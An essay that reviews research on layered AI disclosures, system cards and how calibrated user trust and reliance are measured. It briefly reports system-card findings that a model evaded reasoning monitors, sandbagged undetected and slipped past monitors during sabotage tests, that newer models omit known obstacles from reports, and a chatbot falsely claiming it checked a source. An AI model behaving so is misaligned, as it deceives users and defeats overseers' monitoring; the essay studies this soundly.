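# Do tiered disclosures of AI behaviour produce calibrated user trust?

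## What tiered disclosures are and what they are meant to achieve

In a tiered disclosure, also called a layered disclosure, the maker of a system splits information about it into layers of increasing detail, or into separate versions for different audiences. In AI, the first layer is usually a short notice that every user sees, and the lower layers contain fuller material that a user has to open or look for. Companies and regulators favour tiered disclosures because readers differ in time, expertise and need. They hope each reader will learn enough to depend on the system where it is reliable, and to check or ignore it where it is not.

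### One release and its layers

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2, followed on 17 November with similarly structured documents. Readers could find the following texts about Astra, listed from shortest to longest.

- A line in the product. ChatGPT has for years carried a one-line warning near the text box that it can make mistakes, and everyone who uses it can see that line. Behind it is a help page, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, with a list of typical errors (wrong dates, invented quotations, references to sources that do not exist) and advice to verify anything important. Its likely reader is a user who already has a doubt.
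- A reasoning summary. Many current models generate a long text before they answer, the reasoning trace or "chain of thought", in which they break the problem up and try approaches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a manual for programmers written around the earlier GPT-5.5, states that the company does not expose this text. Programmers can get a summary of it, but only if they ask for one. ChatGPT users have had something similar since 2024, when Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described a screen with details of the reasoning but without the raw text.
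- The announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is mostly a sales document, with benchmark scores, customers' praise and prices, but it has several paragraphs on how the model behaves. Customers and journalists are the obvious readers.
- The safety overview. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has seven points in about a thousand words. The first is that Astra reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own risk rules. A policy adviser or a customer's security team might read this far.
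- The system card, a document in which a developer reports the uses, tests and limits of a deployed system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the same seven points and runs to roughly forty times their length. Safety researchers, auditors and regulators could be expected to read it, as could a few specialist writers.

Those writers add their own layer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the system card for the November release, skipped whatever looked as expected, and passed on the rest with comments. One point Mowshowitz relayed is that the new models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is useful to anyone who gives such a model a task and reads only its final report, and many of these users will never open a system card.

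Readers who go further into OpenAI's disclosures about Astra get more detail and a somewhat more worrying account, as one finding shows. OpenAI runs software that reads the model's reasoning traces for signs of unauthorised behaviour, and Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A one-line warning is too short to include this. The announcement covers it in a short paragraph, with the reassurance that Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. The safety overview, which links to the investigations themselves, adds that when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

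Layers can also diverge over time. The announcement reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to explain how its alignment tests relate to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A reader who saw only the headline figure would miss that caveat. The card's change log has six entries for September alone, including a correction to health scores after a misconfigured test.

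Like OpenAI, Anthropic builds disclosures this way. Its *System Card* (2026), published two days before the Astra release, also opens with an executive summary.

### Depth and audience

A tiered disclosure can be layered by depth or split into versions for different audiences, and the two designs need different evidence. A layered disclosure is written for a single reader who may or may not read past the top layer, so that layer is an extract of the layers below. Audience versions are written for readers with different needs, and no version has to be a shortened form of another.

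OpenAI gives different advice to different audiences. Its guide for families, *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, says invented answers are more likely when the question is ambiguous, the details are complex or very specific, or the answer depends on recent information. Its guide for workplace customers puts the employer's own rules first and asks users to keep a human in the loop for important work. An experiment that compares a long notice with a short one can't show whether parents and office workers need different notices.

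Reasoning traces combine the two ideas, since OpenAI's monitoring software processes the full text while the user gets a summary. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects to this kind of split, arguing that a company that shows users only a "sanitized" summary also decides how well those users, and outside auditors who examine the model after its release, can understand how it works. But Ronacher (2026), a programmer, points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do show their traces, and that these can be long and confusing. Ronacher thinks this is probably a good reason to keep traces separate from what users normally see.

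Layering disclosures by depth predates chatbots. In 2004 the European Union's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, endorsed privacy notices in up to three layers: a short notice, a condensed one and the full text. Similarly, a 2017 revision to the US rule on medical and other research with human subjects requires consent forms to begin with a concise presentation of key information. Researchers have since run trials of both formats.

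In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document that describes what an AI model is for and where it falls short. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) reviewed this and many other forms of AI transparency in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. They consider such concise frameworks important to good disclosure, but warn that requiring disclosure does not ensure that the information is useful or that its recipients can understand it. They also argue that different groups need different explanations, and that too much disclosure can overload readers and lower their trust.

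The fullest early design for layered explanation comes from military research. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, built on two papers from 2018 in which members of the group had set out the idea. They distinguish six kinds of recipient: the people who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions on its output, those whom the decisions affect, those whose data trained it, and examiners such as auditors. They then propose a single "explanation object" that holds everything any of these people might need, from which each takes the relevant part. It has three layers:

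1. Traceability links the explanation to the internal states of the model, so that it is not purely a story made up afterwards.
2. Justification relates the input to the output in terms a person can follow.
3. Assurance refers to policies or rules, to give the recipient confidence that the system does the right thing in general.

Their example is a camera feed from a public marketplace. Software detects what looks like violence, but the audio includes rhythmic chanting, and the scene turns out to be a harmless local dance. Traceability would identify the movements and sounds that led to the result. Justification would explain what the system inferred from them, and assurance would show that it had weighed the harmless interpretation against the aggressive one.

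In this design, each layer links to the one before it, so a user could in principle trace a reassuring statement back to its basis. A product warning and a system card are not linked this way unless someone maintains the link. But the design is a proposal illustrated with scenarios, and the paper reports no trial showing that people made better decisions by using the layers.

### Trust, reliance and the match between them

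In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appear during a chat, a participant asked a chatbot what fees an online marketplace charges its sellers. The chatbot gave commission rates, payment charges and a worked calculation, and credited them all to the marketplace's Help Center. When the participant asked whether the fees were current, the chatbot said it had checked the Help Center that day, which it had no way of doing.

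Suppose this participant now uses the chatbot to help price a second-hand bicycle. *Trust* is the seller's willingness to depend on the chatbot, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the seller uses, checks or rejects the chatbot's figures. Trust and reliance can differ, because a seller who distrusts the chatbot may still use its figures when in a hurry. *Trustworthiness* is how far the chatbot merits that dependence, regardless of the seller's opinion.

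If the seller prices the bicycle using fees that are out of date, that is *overreliance*. Ignoring correct fees is *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and from case to case. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and two users each accept 90 answers. The first user rejects the ten wrong answers, while the second rejects ten right answers and accepts all the wrong ones. Both users' acceptance rates match the chatbot's accuracy, but the first has a *false trust rate* (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) of zero, and the second has a rate of 11%. The users differ in *discrimination*, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

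Another measure is *comprehension*, which means correctly answering questions about what the developer disclosed. People can feel well informed without it. Whether people like a notice is a separate measure. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents gave lower ratings to phrases like "AI can make mistakes" and responded well to direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy". Most of them already knew that these systems make mistakes. Their ratings can help people who write notices choose the wording, but they do not establish that anyone checks more after reading the preferred version.

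Tiered disclosures can achieve their aim without increasing trust. Mei and colleagues describe ideal transparency as giving people the means to decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions are trustworthy, and some people should decide that the system is not. They worry that technical explanations that don't reflect what actually caused an output could persuade critics to trust a system that does not warrant it. A disclosure of that kind would score well on a trust questionnaire but leave its readers worse off. Developers also have a commercial interest in users trusting their systems. OpenAI's Astra announcement tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

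In one of the company's tests, Astra made inaccurate claims about its own capabilities about a third as often as Sol. A false claim of this kind misled the marketplace seller. Someone moving from Sol to Astra has a reason to trust what the model says about its own capabilities more, but also a reason, given the findings about monitoring, to put less weight on a clean-looking reasoning trace. A good disclosure about this release would therefore raise trust in one respect and lower it in another, and a single trust score could miss both changes.

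### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to provide parts of a tiered disclosure. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. Article 53 comes close to requiring different versions for different audiences. Providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the authorities, separate information to companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training content to the public. Under the Act as adopted, the general-purpose duties start in August 2025 and Article 50 applies from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems. The consolidated text gives the current dates.

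California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not one. By default, the operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Another Californian law, SB 53, took effect the same month and requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish a transparency report with each new model, which is close to requiring a system card. These provisions do not require companies to measure whether anyone understood the disclosures or relied on the system more sensibly afterwards.

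### The question in testable form

Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to get the same facts in layers, in one document or not at all, and then having them work with a system that is right on some tasks and wrong on others. They would test comprehension, ask about trust, and record which outputs each person followed. Few studies have done this with a complete tiered AI disclosure. Most of the evidence either concerns a single layer, such as a warning or an explanation, or comes from privacy notices and consent forms and applies to AI by analogy. In both cases, the question is whether the layered version changes what people understand, how willing they are to depend on the system, and what they do with its output, and whether they then follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

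## How calibrated trust is measured

Comprehension tests, trust questionnaires and records of behaviour often give conflicting results, and some common scores cannot show whether a person can tell correct output from incorrect output.

### Comprehension, trust and reliance

Many researchers ask people whether they understood instead of testing their comprehension. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Four recorded understanding, but only as participants' own ratings. Even a perfect comprehension score would not show whether people can identify errors, because a reader who has learned that a system is right 70% of the time knows how many errors to expect but not which answers contain them.

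Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a set of statements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a validated 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and its three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But according to the review, a high or low score does not establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

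Researchers can observe reliance directly, but it is only loosely related to what people report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) split trust into several dimensions and found that only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and that it did so weakly.

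One reason for the mismatch is that people rely on things for reasons other than trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. They thought less of its knowledge, but faced fewer social barriers when asking it than when asking a person.

Behaviour can also change while trust ratings stay the same. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people a forecast of the chance of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In one version, the researchers adjusted the displayed probabilities to allow for people's tendency to misjudge very high and very low ones. Decisions followed the forecasts most closely in this version, but ratings of trust in the model did not differ between versions, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

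### Scoring what people accept

Where every output is clearly right or wrong, and a user either accepts or rejects it, five simple scores are available:

- Acceptance rate for right outputs = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs
- Acceptance rate for wrong outputs = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- False trust rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted
- Judgement accuracy = (right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs
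- Trust gap = stated trust, as a percentage − percentage of outputs that are right

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. User A accepts all 100. User B accepts 70 at random, of which on average 49 are right and 21 are wrong. User C also accepts 70, but 63 are right and 7 are wrong.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | False trust rate | Judgement accuracy |
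|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 30% | 70% |
| B | 49 (70%) | 21 (70%) | 30% | 58% |
| C | 63 (90%) | 7 (23%) | 10% | 86% |

B and C both accept as many answers as the AI gets right. If each also put their trust in the AI at 70%, both would have a trust gap of zero. But only C can tell right answers from wrong ones. B's false trust rate equals the AI's error rate, as would be expected of anyone who accepts answers at random. B's judgement accuracy is lower than A's, because B rejects 21 right answers to stop nine wrong ones.

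A false trust rate is hard to interpret without the AI's error rate. A rate of 30% would be a good result if the system is wrong half the time, but a very poor one if it is wrong one time in ten.

A different problem with the trust gap is that a questionnaire rating of five out of seven is not a percentage. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared trust ratings with an AI's actual performance on the skin lesion images each participant had seen, though participants hardly separated their trust in the AI from their estimate of its accuracy.

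### An AI that is right 95 times in 100

Now suppose the AI improves, and 95 of its 100 answers are right. A still accepts all 100, B accepts 95 at random, and C accepts 95, two of which are wrong.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 95) | Wrong answers accepted (of 5) | False trust rate | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 5% | 95% |
| B | about 90 (95%) | about 5 (95%) | about 5% | about 90% |
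| C | 93 (98%) | 2 (40%) | 2% | 96% |

User A accepts all five of the AI's wrong answers, B accepts nearly all of them, and C rejects three. Yet trust looks fine on average. If all three users said they trusted the AI 95%, their stated trust would match its accuracy exactly, and no false trust rate is above about 5%. A and C are only one point apart in judgement accuracy. Only the acceptance rate for wrong outputs shows the difference between users clearly, and it is based on five answers. In an experiment that showed each person 20 answers drawn at random, more than a third of participants would never see an error.

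Judgement accuracy can even be higher for a careless user than for a careful one. If C kept the acceptance rates from the first example, C would reject nearly four of the five wrong answers but also nine or ten right ones. C's judgement accuracy would be 89%, below A's. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with an unnecessary check, which none of these formulas takes into account.

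Professional training may not solve the problem of rare errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment with physicians, which suggests that they may have difficulty detecting malfunctions in a diagnostic AI.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, dealt with the shortage of errors by having each participant judge eight answers to hard science and mathematics problems, four right and four wrong. They argue that when an AI is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer are usually right, so every kind of explanation appears to work whether or not people evaluate the output.

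### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory separates discrimination from response bias, a general leaning towards one answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. They call the rate at which people follow right advice the hit rate, *H*, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice the false-alarm rate, *F*. Two formulas then give discrimination, written *d′*, and response bias, written *c*:

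- *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the person accepts right and wrong output equally often. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting output, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting it.

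In the first example, where the AI is right 70 times in 100, B has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of about −0.5. C has a *d′* of about 2.0 and a *c* of about −0.3. The formulas give no finite values for A because z(100%) is infinite, but A accepts everything and so is not discriminating.

The distinction matters for any disclosure that tells people to be careful. Suppose B reads a warning and now accepts only 50 answers, still at random. B will accept 15 wrong answers instead of 21, and a researcher who counted only those would report that the warning had reduced overreliance. But B will also accept 14 fewer right answers. The false trust rate is still 30%, and judgement accuracy has dropped from 58% to 50%. *d′* is still zero, so the warning has changed only B's response bias.

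A combined score can mislead in the other direction, by rising when users have not become better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

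The meaning of *d′* also depends on what a study counts as a hit. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people puzzles made of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. A hit was spotting a theme that was really there, so *d′* measures skill at the puzzle, not at judging the AI. Some participants received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly from those of people working alone, but they needed less evidence before answering that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had a higher *d′*, but their knowledge made no difference to *c*.

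### Initial answer, advice, final answer

When a user accepts a correct answer from the AI, the scores described so far don't show whether the user recognised that it was correct or already held the same opinion. To separate these cases, most researchers now have participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer.

Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this sequence. Both exclude cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

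- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect score is 100% on both RAIR and RSR. A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. On tasks with two possible answers, RAIR is the hit rate among disagreements and RSR is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so the two approaches use the same data.

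In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was about 70% in both groups. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a questionnaire would again not have shown the change in behaviour.

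Researchers have to report both RAIR and RSR, because raising one can lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people followed more good advice (higher RAIR) when explanations contained examples than when they were based on features of the case. But explanations with examples also led people to follow more bad advice (lower RSR) than no explanation did.

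Berger and colleagues calculated equivalent rates for ten datasets, covering over 41,000 judgements on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled figures give a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly 0.6, which means that people were weak at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and strongly favoured their own opinion.

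Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how often such a person ends up right, on the assumption that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* is the AI's:

Final accuracy = *h*·*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)·*a*·*H*

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and where the person rightly switches to the AI's answer. If someone who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, the pooled rates give a final accuracy of about 68%. The advice helps, but this person would reach 80% by accepting all of it.

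The design has several weak points.

The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. A participant who always followed the advice would have scored 50%, even though doing so would have been sensible at the AI's normal accuracy. Seeing that many errors may also make people more watchful than they would be in ordinary use.

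The stakes in these studies were low. The hotel-review participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of their basic pay, and those in the study by Palod and colleagues earned 25 cents. Participants in the rain study had no real outing to cancel. Small bonuses give people some reason to pay attention, but they don't reproduce the pressure of a medical or financial decision.

These experiments were short. Participants saw eight problems in one, 16 reviews in another and 20 forecasts in a third. Ventura and colleagues expected trust to become better calibrated over 15 cases, but it did not. That result is weak evidence about people who have used a chatbot every day for a year. Short tests also make RAIR and RSR unreliable for individuals, because with 16 reviews each person's score is based on about four disagreements.

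Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people commit to an initial answer before they saw the advice reduced overreliance, although a similar requirement did not help the physicians looking for malfunctions. Where the requirement does have an effect, the usual design measures people when they are unusually careful. The design also fits some everyday uses badly. For example, a seller who asks a chatbot what fees a marketplace charges probably has no initial answer to defend.

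### How varied the practice is

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. These studies used three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten took a "traditional" view, based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

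The same event can have a different name under each definition. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and follows it, this is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If the person and the AI are both wrong and the person sticks with the answer, this is overreliance in the traditional view, but RAIR and RSR exclude the case.

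The choice of scores varied as much. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, nine RSR and eight underreliance. Scores with the same name can also be calculated differently. In an example with 20 disagreements, the AI is right ten times and wrong ten times, and the person accepts four of the wrong answers. The overreliance formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by all disagreements and gives 20%. Dividing by only the cases where the AI was wrong, as RSR does, gives 40%.

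The studies were more alike in their participants and procedures. Twenty of the 22 collected an initial answer from participants, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI.

Most of the tasks also had a fixed set of answers with one correct option, which makes them a poor match for chatbot use. A user could sensibly accept one part of the reply about marketplace fees, check another and ignore a third, but a score that records only acceptance or rejection cannot capture this.

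## Reasons to expect layering to work, and reasons to expect it to fail

*In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (Hintze, 2017) cites an estimate that an average American internet user would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy statements of all the websites they visit. Hardly anyone would spend that much time, about 40 minutes a day, on privacy statements, and reading a system card for every AI product would be just as unrealistic. This shortage of time is the starting argument for layering, though much of the case against it concerns how companies and readers behave once a short version exists.

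### The case for a short first layer

A first layer lets readers learn the main point with little effort, and even a small amount of extra effort can put them off. From 1989 to 1994, the magazine *US News & World Report* listed its top 25 universities by rank and the next 25 alphabetically, although it gave their ranks too. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) describes a study of changes in rank among universities in the lower half. These changes had no effect while that half was listed alphabetically, but had a significant effect after the magazine began listing all 50 by rank. Readers had the ranks in both formats, but had to do a little sorting to use them when the list was alphabetical.

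Layering also keeps details available to people who need them, sometimes long after they started using a product. Hintze gives the example of someone who decides to flee an abusive spouse and wants to check which apps reveal her location. A summary for the general public might leave that information out, and a pop-up notice from months ago is hard to find again.

Shortening a text without layering it can leave users poorly informed. In 2012 Google merged more than sixty privacy statements into one and removed many details about individual services. The French data protection authority fined the company €150,000, finding that it did not sufficiently inform users about how it processed their data. A layered version could have kept those details beneath the same short summary. Hintze, who defends long statements, recommends this format.

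Evidence that simpler information changes decisions is mixed. In a trial that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, some older Americans received a letter comparing what different Medicare drug plans would cost them personally. 28% of recipients switched plans, compared with 17% of the comparison group, and the letter cut predicted costs by about $100 a year on average. But in a laboratory experiment, replacing a dense investment prospectus with a summary had no measurable effect on what people chose. Unlike the letter's recipients, who had part of the calculation done for them, these investors still had to work out what the facts meant for them.

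### How layering could fail

Layering could fail if few people open the lower layers. Hintze points out that most people never click on the link to a privacy statement, so they often do not know whether the text behind it is long or short. Improving the writing in a lower layer would not attract people who never see it.

The company also chooses what goes in the first layer, and it can mislead people without writing anything false. Hintze discusses a 2013 draft code for mobile apps, under which app makers would answer yes or no for each data type on a fixed list. The maker of a flashlight app that recorded everything its owner typed and sent it to the developer could have answered no to every item, because keystrokes were not on the list. A first layer for an AI system could likewise be accurate but unhelpful if it covered privacy and bias but left out the model's tendency to omit known obstacles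 from its reports.

How a disclosure presents information can matter as much as which information it includes. Waldman's (2018) *Privacy, Notice, and Design* surveyed 564 internet users and found that a privacy policy's design significantly affected their willingness to trust a website, perhaps more than the policy's content did. This was true even when user-friendly designs presented highly invasive uses of data.

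An explanation can also signal competence, whatever its content. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's account of an operation may still conclude from its fluency that the surgeon is skilled. Hintze cites research in which many people believed that the mere presence of a privacy statement meant their data would remain confidential. A long system card could similarly reassure users who have not read it.

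Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, offer a mathematical account of why people might settle for trust when an explanation fails. They treat explaining as a search. The explainer knows *N* concepts, and the listener shares *K* of them. The explainer tries one concept after another until reaching one that the listener already knows and can build on. If all the explainer's concepts are connected, the expected number of attempts is:

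*N* ÷ (*K* + 1)

If an explainer has 100 concepts to try, finding one the listener shares takes about 50 attempts on average when they share only one, but about five when they share 19. Each attempt takes both sides time, so a newcomer may reasonably give up and trust the explainer instead, even when both are honest and want the explanation to succeed. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce fluent but spurious explanations, and that people who accept these may ask for fewer explanations in future. Their argument is theoretical rather than experimental. It also supports writing audience-specific versions, since a writer who knows what the readers already understand can start there.

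Finally, a summary may leave people feeling that they know enough. People who have read nothing about a system at least know that, but after reading four clear bullet points they may think they have seen everything important, and so have less reason to read the rest.

### An illustration with ten facts

Some invented numbers show how these arguments interact. Suppose that ten facts about an AI system matter to its users, and the developer puts four of them in the first layer. All users read that layer and grasp 80% of it. Then 10% of users open the rest and grasp 60% of it. The average user knows:

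(4 × 0.8) + (6 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 3.2 + 0.36 = 3.56 facts

Suppose instead that the developer publishes a single long text, and that 20% of users read it and grasp half of its 10 facts. The average user then knows 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 fact.

| Design and share of users who open the lower layer | First-layer facts known (of 4) | Lower-layer facts known (of 6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, 0% | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
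| Layered, 1% | 3.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| Layered, 10% | 3.2 | 0.36 | 3.56 |
| Layered, 25% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Layered, 50% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Layered, 100% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Single long text | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Users learn far more facts in total from a layered disclosure than from the long text. But if 10% of users open the lower layer, very few learn the six facts in it, fewer than would from the long text. Layering improves knowledge of those six facts only if more than one user in six opens the lower layer. A test of overall comprehension would not reveal this problem, because the total hardly changes as the share of users who open the lower layer rises from 0% to 10%.

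The developer's choice of what to put in the first layer therefore matters a great deal, because a fact reaches 80% of users if it is there and 6% if it is not. The seller who asked a chatbot about marketplace fees most needed to know that the chatbot could not check the Help Center.

The assumption that everyone reads the first layer is probably too optimistic. If only 20% do, and half of them open the rest, the average falls to 1.0 facts per user, the same as for the long text. But users can also learn facts secondhand. If a journalist writes about a fact from the lower layer and 30% of users learn it from the article, that adds nearly 0.3 facts per user, not much less than users gain by reading the lower layer themselves.

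These figures cover only comprehension, which does not guarantee that a user can spot wrong answers.

### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) gives reason to expect little from redesigns such as layering. The paper examines laws that make one party to a transaction give the other standard information, so that the other can choose wisely. Lenders have to set out credit terms, for example, and doctors have to describe the alternatives to surgery. The paper concludes from research on these laws that they regularly fail, and that failure is inherent in the method.

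They do not deny that information can help people decide, but they argue that a mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and readers find, understand and use them. If each of those five steps succeeds 70% of the time (another invented figure), all five succeed together only about 17% of the time. Many people also do not want to make the decision themselves. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the professors' later book, repeats their example of a study in which half of patients wanted their doctor to make treatment decisions.

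A good first layer for one AI product may solve the problem of length, but it does not stop disclosures from accumulating, and may add to them. Ben-Shahar (2014), in a summary of the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, distinguishes "overload" within a disclosure from the "accumulation" of many disclosures. A US consumer agency designed a much better mortgage form, which did well in the agency's tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive when completing a real loan. Ben-Shahar compares attention to common grazing land, because each new mandate uses some of it and leaves less for the others.

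Ben-Shahar also lists summary disclosure among the methods regulators have already tried. When critics of the book hoped simplification would help, the two professors replied in *Response to Disclosurites*, in The Regulatory Review, that simplification had "barely budged the meter". Ideally, they would repeal all useless mandates.

Their argument applies best to disclosures that require a lot of effort from readers. Choosing a mortgage means comparing interest rates, fees and penalties, and guessing how long one will keep the loan. A notice that tells chatbot users to check quotations requires one simple action. The record of other mandates is a reason to doubt that people will do it, but not a reason to skip testing the notice. Bubb similarly prefers testing individual disclosures to presuming that they all fail. Repealing mandates would not end disclosure either. Margaret Jane Radin, in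 an essay whose abstract appeared on a Public Citizen blog, objects that many mandates respond to what companies do when they are free to design their own fine print.

Bubb also raises a calibration problem. Researchers asked smokers how many of every 100 smokers would die from a smoking-related illness. The correct answer is about 50. By Bubb's calculation, 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk, and the rest were accurate or overestimated it. A frightening picture on the packet tends to raise everyone's estimate, which helps those who underestimate the risk but makes everyone else less accurate. Giving the true figure could, in theory, correct errors in both directions. By analogy, a first layer that only urges caution could lead users who are already wary of AI to reject more correct answers. Error rates for particular tasks could raise trust where it is too low and reduce it where it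 is too high, if people read and understood them.

### Readers who act for others

Hintze, formerly Microsoft's chief privacy counsel, offers the most persuasive reply to the general critique. Regulators, journalists and campaigners read long documents even if users don't, and they can publicise or punish what they find. The US Federal Trade Commission bases most of its privacy cases on companies' deceptive statements about their own practices, so a detailed statement gives it more to enforce. Writing the document can also change the company, because staff have to find out what data each department collects and may discover that decisions which seemed harmless separately look much worse together.

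Company accounts work similarly. Few small investors read them, but professionals do. A contributor to The Regulatory Review argues that reports certified by accountants probably reduce fraud, and that they help courts and regulators act against it.

Loewenstein and colleagues present evidence that disclosure can change the behaviour of the people and companies it exposes. After firms received public grades for their environmental performance, those with poor grades improved relative to the others. In the District of Columbia, an announcement named the eight doctors whom drug companies paid the most for speaking. Their payments fell significantly the next year compared with those of the next eight highest earners, who were not named. There is also some evidence that publishing executives' salaries has backfired by pushing them up, as boards try to pay more than their rivals. Loewenstein and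 colleagues strongly support disclosure, but they conclude that when it helps, the cause is often a change in producers' behaviour rather than consumers'.

Ben-Shahar answers that expert intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. That is plausible for a toaster, which a reviewer can buy and test, but less so for facts that only an AI developer can observe, such as what its monitoring software finds in full reasoning traces. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also exclude reports to government from their critique, so it hardly applies to the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires developers to give the authorities.

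Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would give experts an even larger role. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they propose that scientific communities verify and certify the performance of AI systems, instead of developers trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations.

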